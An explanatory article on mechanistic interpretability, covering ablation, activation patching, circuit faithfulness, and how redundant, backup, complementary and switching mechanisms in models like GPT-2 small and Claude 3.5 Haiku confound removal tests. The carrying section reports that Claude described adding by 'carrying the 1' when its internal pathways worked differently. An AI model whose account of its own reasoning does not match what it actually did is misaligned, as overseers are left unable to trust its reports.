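# When a language model computes one behaviour through several mechanisms at once

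## How researchers divide a language model into parts and test them

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Training sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, but nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network carries out. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover that procedure by examining the network's internals. Researchers divide the network into parts, interfere with the parts, and measure how the output changes. This works best when each behaviour has one mechanism, but quite often a behaviour has several.

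GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three small units in its later layers copy the name to the output. When Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) switched off all three in *Interpretability in the Wild*, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal with their own set-up, and the preference changed by 0.28 from a starting value of 2.57, or about 11%.

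The three units may never have mattered much, or they may normally do the job and other units take over when they are removed. The second explanation is correct here, but removing the units can't show that by itself. Studying the remaining units one by one in the undamaged model isn't enough either. Gong and colleagues proved that a unit that stays silent until another fails can give exactly the same readings in that model as a unit that does nothing.

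### The model as a running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual way of dividing a transformer into parts. For each token of the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts out as a code for the token and its position. The streams then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from one token's stream to another's, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of neurons that transforms the information at each token separately. Heads and MLPs both read from the stream, compute something, and add the result back to it. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

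After the last layer, $L$, the stream at the final token is therefore

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{r} a_{k,r} + m_k\Big),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting code, $a_{k,r}$ is what head $r$ of layer $k$ added, and $m_k$ is what that layer's MLP added. Every token $t$ in the vocabulary has its own output direction $u_t$, and the product $u_t \cdot h_L$ is the token's score, or logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token.

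Since $h_L$ is a sum, so is the gap between any two logits. Write $c_i$ for the terms above, and the logit margin between the right name and the wrong one is

$$(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot h_L \;=\; \sum_i \,(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot c_i .$$

Each component gets a line in the accounts. (There is a wrinkle. Transformers rescale the stream before each reading, a step called layer normalisation. For a fixed input this mostly amounts to multiplying everything by one number, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain, so the accounts still work. But removing a component can change that number, and then every other line changes a little too.)

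The architecture leaves so much room for parallel routes because different combinations of contributions can add up to the same total. Suppose four heads contribute +2, +1.5, +1 and −1 to the margin. The total is 3.5, so the model outputs "Mary", and it would still do so with any one of the four missing. The number of routes also multiplies with depth. At a single token, information can pass through or skip each of GPT-2 small's 24 attention and MLP blocks, which gives about 17 million paths from input to output, even without counting heads separately. These routes need not be exact duplicates. Wang and colleagues think perfectly redundant parts are unlikely, and suggest that redundancy appears more readily when one looks at a narrow slice of the model's behaviour.

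*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why the margin is a better measure than probability or accuracy. A component that adds 2 to a token's logit might raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the rest of the model contributes. Accuracy is worse still, because it doesn't change until an effect is large enough to cross a threshold. The margin is also unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally, such as those that determine that the next word should be a name. Its weakness is that it can rise when only the wrong answer's logit has changed, so it helps to look at the two logits separately.

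The sentence about Mary and John belongs to a task called indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang and colleagues built from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small has an average margin of 3.56. A margin of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model scores the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences. IOI has become one of the most studied tasks in the field, so much of what researchers know about parallel mechanisms comes from one small model and one kind of sentence.

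### What to put in place of a missing part

Removing a component from a running model is called ablation. Later layers still need a value in place of the component's output, so the experimenter has to choose one.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Zero is an arbitrary value to the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. If a head always outputs something near 7, later layers may rely on that value, so zeroing the head can break them for reasons unrelated to the task. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over a set of reference texts, and resampling ablation uses its output on one other text.

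Mean ablation and resampling deliberately delete less than zero ablation does. They remove whatever varies across the reference texts and keep whatever is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so a mean-ablated head no longer carries information about *which* name to output, but still carries the information that a name should come next. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows how much the choice of method can change the result, using a tiny transformer whose true algorithm was known in advance. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every text, so resampling doesn't change what the connection carries, and the connection looks useless. It looks essential under zero ablation, which removes the position information.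 Both results are valid, because the choice of replacement determines which question the experiment answers.

The replacements also differ in how much they remove, though a paper would describe any of them as "ablating the neuron". *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts them all on one scale. Suppose, for illustration, that a neuron has activation 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. The midpoint, 3, carries no information about truth. The scale assigns a dose of +1 to the intact value, 0 to the midpoint and −1 to the value on the false statement. Setting the neuron to 3 therefore removes the signal exactly. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −1.5, which reverses the signal and makes it stronger than any the neuron produces naturally on this pair. Using the neuron's value from another true statement may leave the dose close to +1 and remove almost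 none of the signal.

### Copying activations between runs

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two similar prompts with different answers, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and replace a component's output in one run with its output from the other. If the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" shift, the component carries information about the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the same sentence would instead find components that respond to the language. Because a patch only detects components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, the choice of prompts matters about as much as the choice of component.

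*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) describes activation patching as three runs: a clean run on the original prompt, a corrupt run on a prompt that lacks the relevant signal, and a patched run that mixes the two. Researchers can copy a component's activation from the corrupt run into the clean one, which is called noising or resampling ablation, to test whether the component is necessary. They can also copy its activation from the clean run into the corrupt one, which is called denoising, to test whether the component is sufficient.

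It is tempting to treat these as mirror images. Heimersheim and Nanda show that they aren't, using two components A and B that feed a third:

| | Damage A alone in an intact run | Restore A alone in a damaged run |
|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both A and B | Answer breaks | No effect |
| Either A or B is enough | No effect | Answer returns |

Ordinary ablation disables one part of the model in an otherwise intact run. In the bottom row, a researcher who uses only this method will see no effect from disabling A alone or B alone, and will rule out both.

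Restoring can also mislead, because a late component's activation in the clean run depends on the clean outputs of everything before it. Copying in that activation brings back the results of all that earlier work, so the answer can return even if the component did only the last step.

### Direct and indirect effects

A head can change the answer by adding to the final sum itself, or by changing what later components read and hence what *they* add. The first is its direct effect and the second its indirect effect. Ordinary patching mixes them together. To pull them apart, Wang and colleagues devised path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen paths and leaves the other heads running on what they would have read anyway. (In their version the MLPs may pass the change along.)

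When the researchers patched only the paths leading to the logits, a few late heads stood out. Patching three of them lowered the margin. These are the name mover heads of the opening case, which copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the output. Patching two others raised the margin, so those heads reduce it in the intact model. Four heads in earlier layers affect the answer indirectly, by steering the name movers away from "John". Researchers who measured only direct effects would probably have missed these four.

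The distinction also gives a way to measure compensation. For an ablation at some layer, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) defines the compensatory effect as the total change in the direct effects of everything downstream:

$$CE = \sum_{l \,\in\, \text{later parts}} \big[\,DE_{\text{ablated}}(l) - DE(l)\,\big].$$

Suppose a head directly contributes 2.0 to the margin, and removing it makes the later parts contribute a total of 1.5 more than before. The margin then falls by 0.5, so an experimenter who looks only at the output would estimate the head's importance as a quarter of its direct contribution.

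### Circuits, and how to grade them

A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that reproduces much of its performance on a task. The one that Wang and colleagues found for IOI has 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, some suppress attention to the repeated name, and the name movers copy the one that is left. To test a circuit, one ablates everything outside it and sees how well the remainder does. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, score this faithfulness as

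$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the margin, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full network, and $\varnothing$ the network with every component ablated. If the full model has a margin of 3.5, the fully ablated one 0.5, and the circuit 2.9, then $f = 2.4/3.0 = 0.8$. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 that it matches the model.

A circuit can also score above 1, outperforming the full model, if it leaves out the heads that push against the right answer. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports a case of the same distortion. Its tool picks out the components behind a single prediction. The prediction survives 33% of the time when zeros replace everything else, but 3% of the time when resampled values do, because zeroing also removes the components that oppose the prediction.

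The IOI circuit scored 87% on a slightly simpler formula that leaves out the ablated baseline. Miller and colleagues reran the test with small changes of method. The score fell when they replaced activations with resampled values instead of averages, and the median rose well above 100% when they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads. The 87% therefore means little unless the method is reported with it. Scores on single prompts also varied widely around the average.

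And faithfulness has a blind spot that no recipe fixes. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits side by side and either one is enough. A researcher who finds one of them will measure perfect faithfulness and miss half the story. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, completeness: the circuit and the model should stay alike under further damage. For every set $K$ of components in the circuit, the gap

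$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $F$ is the average margin, $M$ the full model, and $\setminus K$ means "with $K$ removed". In the example, let $K$ be the whole of the circuit that the researcher found. The circuit now has nothing left, the model carries on with its twin, and the gap is large.

Checking every subset is hard because even 26 heads have about 67 million of them. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole families of heads, and the gaps stayed small. When they searched deliberately for subsets with large gaps, they found some as large as 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original margin, so the best-known circuit in the field fails this harder test of completeness.

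Their last criterion, minimality, rules out components that contribute nothing. For each component $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other components such that removing $v$ *after* removing $K$ makes a real difference. $K$ is removed first because removing a component makes no difference while another that does the same job is still active. All the IOI components passed, though some changed the margin by only about 1% of its original value. In practice, circuits are rarely necessary, sufficient and small all at once. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. There may also be more than one circuit that does well.

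### Sparse features and attribution graphs

Heads and MLPs are coarse units, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A newer approach trains a substitute for the MLPs made of sparse features, which are artificial neurons that tend to represent one recognisable concept each, with only a few active at once. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built such a substitute with 30 million features for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each prompt they studied, they drew an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features and whose arrows show how strongly one feature influences another. Parallel routes to the answer appear as separate chains of arrows, so researchers can see them without first removing any part of the model. But the graph describes the substitute, and it includes "error nodes" for whatever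 the features fail to reproduce. It also uses the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by suppressing groups of features in the original model and observing the output. They got a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

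## Six ways in which mechanisms can share a behaviour

Suppose two mechanisms, A and B, both take part in producing an answer. The effect of removing A depends on how the two combine, and six kinds of combination cover most of what people have found in language models.

Complementary mechanisms each supply a necessary part of the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, one pathway estimates the sum and another works out its last digit. Redundant mechanisms run at the same time, although either would be enough. In GPT-2 small, several heads that detect the second "John" in a sentence feed a later head that seems to need only one of them.

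Additive mechanisms each contribute an amount, and the amounts sum. Models often recall facts this way, with several components each raising the right answer's logit. Opposing mechanisms push in opposite directions. In GPT-2 small, the two late heads that lower the margin for "Mary" oppose the name movers.

A backup mechanism contributes little until another one fails, like a hospital generator in a power cut. The attention heads that take over when someone removes the name movers are an example. A model switches when it uses different mechanisms for different inputs of the same task, as a commuter might cycle on dry days and take the bus on wet ones. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, which has arithmetic heuristics that fire only when the numbers fall in a certain range.

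### What removing each mechanism does

Let the margin be 4 in the intact model and 0 with both mechanisms gone. Five of the six kinds then give rows like these (the numbers are invented):

| | Intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Redundant | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| Additive | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup (B covers for A) | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 0 | +3.5 |
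| Opposing | 4 | −2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The last column measures how far the two removals fail to add up. Let $E_A$ be the fall in the margin from removing A alone, $E_B$ the fall from removing B alone, and $E_{AB}$ the fall from removing both. The interaction is

$$I = E_{AB} - (E_A + E_B).$$

In the complementary row, removing either mechanism alone lowers the margin by the full 4, so adding the single effects counts the same loss twice and $I = 4 - (4+4) = -4$. In the redundant row, removing either one alone leaves the margin unchanged, so $I = 4 - (0+0) = 4$. The additive row gives $4 - (2+2) = 0$ and the backup row $4 - (0.5+0) = 3.5$. In the opposing row, removing B *raises* the margin by 2, so its effect is −2 and $I = 4 - (6-2) = 0$.

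A negative interaction therefore means that each mechanism depends on the other, and a positive one means that they can at least partly replace each other. Zero means that each contributes the same amount regardless of the other. Opposing mechanisms are additive mechanisms whose effects have opposite signs. Their interaction is also zero, so the signs of their single effects are what distinguish them from other additive mechanisms.

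Redundancy and backup are harder to tell apart. If B fully compensated for the removal of A, the backup row would be 4, 4, 4, 0, the same as the redundant row, and removing A, B or both would not distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires measuring what B adds to the residual stream in the intact model, where a redundant mechanism already contributes and a backup mostly doesn't.

A clearly non-zero interaction also means that some later component reads from both A and B, or that one of them reads from the other. The final logits are a sum, so if A and B both wrote directly to the output and nothing else reacted to their removal, the interaction would be zero, apart from the small distortion that layer normalisation causes.

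All this assumes that we measure the margin. Suppose instead that we measure the probability of "Mary" when the model can choose only between "Mary" and "John". In the additive row, that probability is 98% in the intact model, 88% after either removal, and 50% after both. Each removal alone lowers it by 10 percentage points and removing both lowers it by 48, an interaction of +28 points, so the mechanisms look partly redundant. If we measure accuracy instead, neither removal alone appears to have any effect, so the same additive pair looks fully redundant.

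### Why averages hide switching

Switching has no row in the table because it only shows up across inputs. Suppose that half the inputs of a task use A and the other half use B:

| | Intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that use A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Inputs that use B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Averaged over inputs, switching gives exactly the same values as the additive row. Computing the interaction for each input doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since it is zero on every input in both. They differ only in how the effect of removing A varies across inputs. Removing A causes a drop of 2 on every input if the mechanisms are additive, but a drop of 4 on half the inputs and none on the rest if the model switches. An experimenter who reports only average effects leaves out this difference.

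(Switching isn't the only thing that can hide in this average. If A and B are complementary on half the inputs and redundant on the other half, the average again comes to 4, 2, 2, 0.)

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* traced a separate circuit for each example, across six tasks and seven models, and found that the circuits within a task share a large proportion of their components. This is evidence against wholesale switching in those tasks, but the models could still switch between a few components in the middle of circuits that begin and end the same way. The study used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection while all the others remain in place, so it would tend to miss redundant connections.

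### Causes that a removal test misses

Removal experiments rest on an idea David Hume suggested in 1748, that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. David Lewis developed this into a formal theory in 1973. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers have adopted the theory without paying enough attention to its known failures. Two of those failures correspond to the redundant and backup rows.

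One is overdetermination, where an effect has several causes and each is sufficient. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it. So if a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock caused the bottle to shatter, which is absurd.

The other is preemption, where one cause acts first and prevents another from taking effect. Now Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle before Billy's can hit it. Suzy's throw is clearly the cause, yet the bottle would have broken without it. Mueller classes backup heads as preemption and says that simple ablation will find the main component but not its backup, unless the researcher removes the main one first. This holds for the backups in real models, which, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, usually compensate for only part of the loss. In the backup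 row, the fall of 0.5 reveals A, but if the backup were perfect, single ablations would miss A as well.

Overdetermination can arise in a network that works by adding things up if a neuron's response levels off. In Mueller's example, two neurons both drive a third. Either one alone takes the third close to its ceiling, and the other then adds very little, so removing just one barely changes the third's response. The two neurons needn't detect the same thing. One might respond to geographical terms and the other to political terms, while both feed a neuron that predicts country names, and they would look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions.

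Mueller concedes much of the objection that networks deal in quantities, so even a partial cause should have a measurable effect. As of 2024, nobody had demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and when several components promote the same output, their effects often add, which makes each one detectable. But researchers usually keep only the components whose effect exceeds some threshold, so they can still miss partial causes. If models store some kinds of information redundantly more often than others, removal experiments will systematically understate those kinds, so missing a few components for the sake of a faster search can bias the results.

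Thresholds cause the same problem in the legal and philosophical literature. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane and Julie both poison Bob. Neither act is necessary if each gives a lethal dose, as in the redundant row, and neither is sufficient if each gives half a lethal dose, as in the complementary row. The problem arises when Jane gives half a lethal dose and Julie gives a whole one. With Jane as A, the table row is then 4, 4, 0, 0, the same as if Jane had given Bob no poison.

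Jane is a cause here under two formal definitions by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, but not under a later one by Halpern. Excluding her seems reasonable if she gave 1% of a lethal dose, but much less so if she gave 99%. Dyrkolbotn therefore prefers to ask whether an act *contributed* to the outcome, and would call a possible cause preempted only if there is independent evidence that something blocked it. This seems like good advice for interpretability too. A row of 4, 4, 4, 0 doesn't show whether B was contributing all along or was only a backup, so we need independent evidence, which B's own output in the intact run provides.

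Large models have too many components to try removing every combination, so Mueller suggests switching components off where they are active and on where they aren't, then keeping any component that matters in either test.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the two-directional test to sort the connections that feed a receiving component into AND, OR and ADDER gates. In an AND gate, the receiver affects the output only if every input is present. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share. These are the complementary, redundant and additive kinds at the scale of single connections.

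A toy transformer that the researchers built shows how little it takes to get from one gate to another. Two heads each output 1 when active and 0 when removed, and a later component receives their sum, $s$. What it does with the sum decides the gate:

$$\text{AND: } \max(0,\, s-1) \qquad \text{OR: } 1-\max(0,\, 1-s) \qquad \text{ADDER: } \max(0,\, s)$$

The sums show why damage and restoration find different inputs. In an intact run, $s = 2$ and the AND and OR gates both output 1. Removing one head lowers $s$ to 1, so the AND gate's output drops to 0 while the OR gate's stays at 1.

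In a fully damaged run, $s = 0$ and the AND and OR gates both output 0. Restoring one head raises $s$ to 1, so the OR gate outputs 1 and the AND gate still outputs 0. The ADDER gate's output changes whether one head is damaged or restored. So Chen and colleagues run both searches and label a connection AND if they find it only by damage, OR if they find it only by restoration, and ADDER if they find it by both.

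Most automatic methods for finding circuits use only damage, and they differ in how they handle an OR gate. One method, ACDC, tries removing connections one at a time and discards those that make little difference. It discards the first input of an OR gate that it tests, then keeps the second because the behaviour now depends on it. The order of the search determines which input is kept, but the resulting circuit can still be perfectly faithful. Edge attribution patching misses both inputs because it never removes one before checking the other.

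Chen and colleagues used edge attribution patching to find circuits of 500 connections for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, then removed each circuit and tested the rest of the model. Accuracy was 61% after they removed a circuit found by damage alone, and 38% after they removed one found by combining damage and restoration.

They also took pairs of connections that they had sorted into gates, removed one or both, and measured how much the receiver still influenced the output. They used KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The interactions in the last column are calculated from their figures using the formula above.

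| | Both kept | One removed | The other removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.44 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 | +0.26 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0 | +0.03 |

These rows closely resemble the invented ones for complementary, redundant and additive mechanisms. Some resemblance is inevitable, because the sorting rule selects connections that behave this way. But the rule doesn't guarantee that any connections fall into the OR class, and some do. Removing a connection leaves the head that sends the signal running as before, so the other head has no failure to react to. The OR row therefore looks more like overdetermination than like a backup taking over. This partly supplies the case that Mueller found missing in 2024, though in a small model.

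The measured proportion of each gate depends heavily on the search method. In circuits of 1,000 connections for the same task, ACDC gave 259 AND, 312 ADDER and 429 OR connections. Edge attribution patching gave 321, 433 and 246. EdgePruning, which learns an adjustable mask over the connections, gave 222, 605 and 173. The share of OR connections thus ranges from 17% to 43% in one model on one task, so none of these proportions is a fact about GPT-2 small alone. Chen and colleagues explain that ACDC keeps whatever passes its threshold, while the other two methods favour connections with large individual effects, which tend to be ADDER connections.

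The functions of the connected heads are more informative. When the researchers compared their gates with the circuit that Wang and colleagues had mapped by hand, they found that the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads that do the same job, while the inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different jobs. For example, name movers need input both from heads that detect the repetition and from heads that suppress attention to the repeated name. We would expect this pattern if the sorting into gates reflects real structure in the model.

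However, three gates don't cover every way mechanisms can share a behaviour. Chen and colleagues note that their procedure can't identify XOR, in which either input works alone but the two together cancel out. Opposing mechanisms have no dedicated gate, and a search that averages over many sentences can miss switching.

### Identical copies and different structures

An engineer who makes a system redundant usually installs a second copy of the same part, such as a second identical engine on a boat. Biologists use the word degeneracy, with no implication of decay, for different structures that can perform the same function. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, gives the example of a boat with both sails and oars. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally wrote the standard treatment of the idea in a 2001 review, and *Degeneracy*, a later paper on robustness and evolution,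 credits them with showing how widespread it is in living things.

Both boats produce the redundant row of the removal table, because on a breezy day with a fit crew each keeps moving after losing one means of propulsion and stops after losing both. They differ when conditions change. Identical engines respond the same way to everything, so contaminated fuel stops both, whereas sails fail in a calm and oars fail when the crew is exhausted. *Networked buffering* makes the general point that degenerate components respond alike under some conditions but not all.

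Redundant mechanisms, as defined at the start of this section, can be of either type, but in language models most are probably degenerate, since training doesn't require exact duplicates. Mueller's geography and politics neurons, for example, look interchangeable on questions about countries but would behave differently on a question about parliamentary procedure. So a removal experiment on one set of inputs gives little evidence about whether two mechanisms would compensate for each other on another set.

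### The polyphonic account

Queloz and Beckmann group many of these cases under the term polyphony, which they take from Mikhail Bakhtin's account of the many independent voices in Dostoevsky's novels. They ask when we can say that a model *understands* something, and so when to trust it. They argue that language models, whose outputs come from many mechanisms of uneven reliability, don't fit the common assumption that understanding is located in one place in the mind and shows in everything a person does with a subject.

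Queloz and Beckmann distinguish three levels at which several mechanisms can share a behaviour. At the level of features, researchers use the label "the Texas feature" in Claude 3.5 Haiku for a group of Texas-related features that jointly do one job. At the level of connections, several pathways within one circuit can lead to the same output, and they may complement, duplicate or oppose each other. At the level of whole circuits, the same task can have several circuits with little overlap, each sufficient on its own. The evidence is uneven across these levels. For whole circuits it relies on repeated searches in GPT-2, and Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge that most of the detailed findings come from relatively small models.

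Their account identifies two mistakes that follow from expecting a single mechanism. The first is to conclude that a model is guessing on inputs where a known sound circuit for the task is inactive. Another sound circuit may be handling those inputs, as happens with redundancy and switching. The second is to conclude that a model has no proper method because a crude heuristic contributes to its answer. Crude rules can be complementary mechanisms that combine into an exact rule, as they do in Claude's addition.

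When mechanisms oppose each other, a model can also answer wrongly even though it has a mechanism that computes the right answer, so testing only its answers can wrongly suggest that it lacks one. Queloz and Beckmann cite work on syllogisms in which one circuit correctly determines whether an argument is valid, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content override the result if the premises are implausible. In another study they cite, on balancing parentheses, amplifying the reliable mechanisms already in the models raised accuracy from roughly zero to nearly 100%.

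The most useful part of the account for interpreting removal experiments is its distinction between two forms of polyphony. A computation is compositionally polyphonic if several contributions have to work together, and realisationally polyphonic if more than one circuit can carry it out. A computation can be both, which makes the removal table considerably harder to interpret. Suppose that A and B together produce the answer, that C and D together also produce it, and that the margin is 4 as long as either pair is whole and 0 otherwise. Each row of the table gives the margin with neither component removed, then the first, the second and both. The row for A and B is 4, 4, 4, 4, because C and D still produce the answer, so A and B appear to have no role in the task. The row for A and C is 4, 4, 4, 0, so they look redundant, although neither can produce the answer by itself. The dependence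 between A and B appears only after C is removed, when their row becomes 4, 0, 0, 0.

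## Arithmetic: rough size, last digits and rotating number codes

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" with 95 without writing out any steps. Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph for this sum shows two parallel pathways. One estimates the sum's rough size. Features for numbers of about the right size feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other pathway computes the last digit. Its features respond to one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, and they activate a feature for sums that end in 5.

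Each pathway alone is consistent with many answers. Two numbers below 100 can have any sum from 0 to 198, and 20 of those sums end in 5. If "near 92" means anything from 88 to 97, ten numbers qualify. Ten consecutive whole numbers contain every last digit exactly once, so only 95 ends in 5. The rough estimate can therefore be off by a few units without changing the answer. It can't be much vaguer, though, because a range from 83 to 102 would include both 85 and 95.

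The two pathways are complementary, since neither gives the answer alone. This can happen even if all they do is add to the logits. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the rough-size pathway adds 4 to the logit of every number from 88 to 97, and the last-digit pathway adds 4 to the logit of every number ending in 5:

| | Logit of 95 | Logit of 94 | Logit of 85 | Lead of 95 over the best wrong answer |
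|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pathways | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rough size removed | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Last digit removed | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column reads 4, 0, 0, 0, which is the complementary pattern. Measuring the margin against one fixed wrong answer can make a pathway look useless. This happens to the rough-size pathway when the wrong answer is 94, because 95 keeps its whole lead of 4 without that pathway, and to the last-digit pathway when the wrong answer is 85. In a task with many possible answers, it is safer to compare the right answer with whichever wrong one currently scores highest.

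Interventions on Claude are consistent with separate pathways for rough size and last digits. Suppressing the rough-size features of the inputs also suppresses the feature for sums near 92, but does not affect the last-digit pathway. Suppressing the feature for 6 and 9 spreads the model's answers over about five neighbouring numbers.

### Carrying the one

At school, most people learn to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and add it to the tens. Claude's two pathways don't need a carry, because the rough estimate is of the whole sum, which already includes the extra ten. Yet when Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method and said it had "carried the 1". They drew a second graph for this longer conversation and found the same features active as before.

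Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a different process, in which training adjusted its weights to predict the right token. Its description may therefore not match how it adds, so asking a model how it reached an answer is a poor way to find out how many mechanisms it used.

Other models do hold information about carries. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained simple classifiers to detect carries from the internal state of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one layer at a time. By layer 19, they identified carries in the ones, tens and hundreds almost perfectly. But by the same layer they could also identify the sum, which, together with the two numbers being added, determines where the carries were. The classifiers show that the information is present, but showing that the model uses it would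 require an intervention.

The evidence for the last-digit feature itself is stronger. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in many texts that contain no visible sum. In a list of astronomical measurements, it responded where an observation had begun at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45. It also responded in citations of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, 36 years after 1959, so a model that knows roughly when the journal began can work out the year from the volume number.

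In one such citation, the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of 9 + 9. The century and decade stayed the same, which suggests that another pathway supplies them. Merely suppressing the feature had little direct effect on the output, because most of its influence went through later features for sums.

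Lindsey and colleagues call these "lookup table" features because they amount to a memorised addition table for single digits. The model uses the table's entries differently depending on the context. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards saying "9", but they also activate features that mark the 9 as an intermediate step, and the model correctly answers 27.

### A bag of heuristics

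The Claude graphs cover a handful of prompts. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the mechanisms behind addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They worked with prompts such as "226-68=", kept only those that the model answered correctly, and paired each with a random second prompt, such as "21+17=". Then they patched one attention head or MLP layer at a time from the second run into the first. If $p$ stands for probabilities before a patch and $q$ for those after it, the effect of the patch is

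$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{q_{38}}{p_{38}} + \frac{p_{158}}{q_{158}}\right) - 1,$$

where 158 is the right answer and 38 the answer to the other prompt. A patch that changes nothing scores 0. If a patch triples the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and halves that of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4, then $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(3 + 2) - 1 = 1.5$.

Only a few attention heads had much effect. Each copies information about one of the numbers, or about the operator, to the final position, where the MLPs from layer 16 onwards raise the logit of the right answer. In Llama3-8B, the resulting circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four operations. It still gave correct answers when its later MLPs were reduced to about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation matter only for that operation.

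Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder after division, or when the two numbers are the same. Some raise the logits of suitable answers directly, and some produce information that later neurons use. For 226 − 68, many rules apply at once, and their small contributions add up to a high logit for 158.

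As with 36 + 59, vague rules can together single out one number. For example, three numbers from 150 to 180 end in 8, but a second range rule that stopped at 165 would leave only 158.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". To check how much of the circuit these heuristics cover, they compared the prompts that activate each neuron most strongly with the prompts that each heuristic should cover, and assigned the neuron to a heuristic if the overlap was above 60%. This classified 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation. They acknowledge that, because they drew up the list of heuristics by looking at activation patterns, it is biased towards patterns that people recognise easily.

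The researchers tested the causal role of each type of heuristic by setting all its neurons to zero and comparing accuracy on 100 prompts that the heuristic covers with accuracy on 100 that it doesn't. For most types, accuracy fell further on the prompts it covers, as expected if the neurons do what their label suggests. But the average fall was only 29 percentage points, from 95%. Some neurons don't respond to every prompt that their rule covers, so removing them has no effect on those prompts. Several other heuristics also support the right answer to each prompt, and they are often enough for the model to still produce it.

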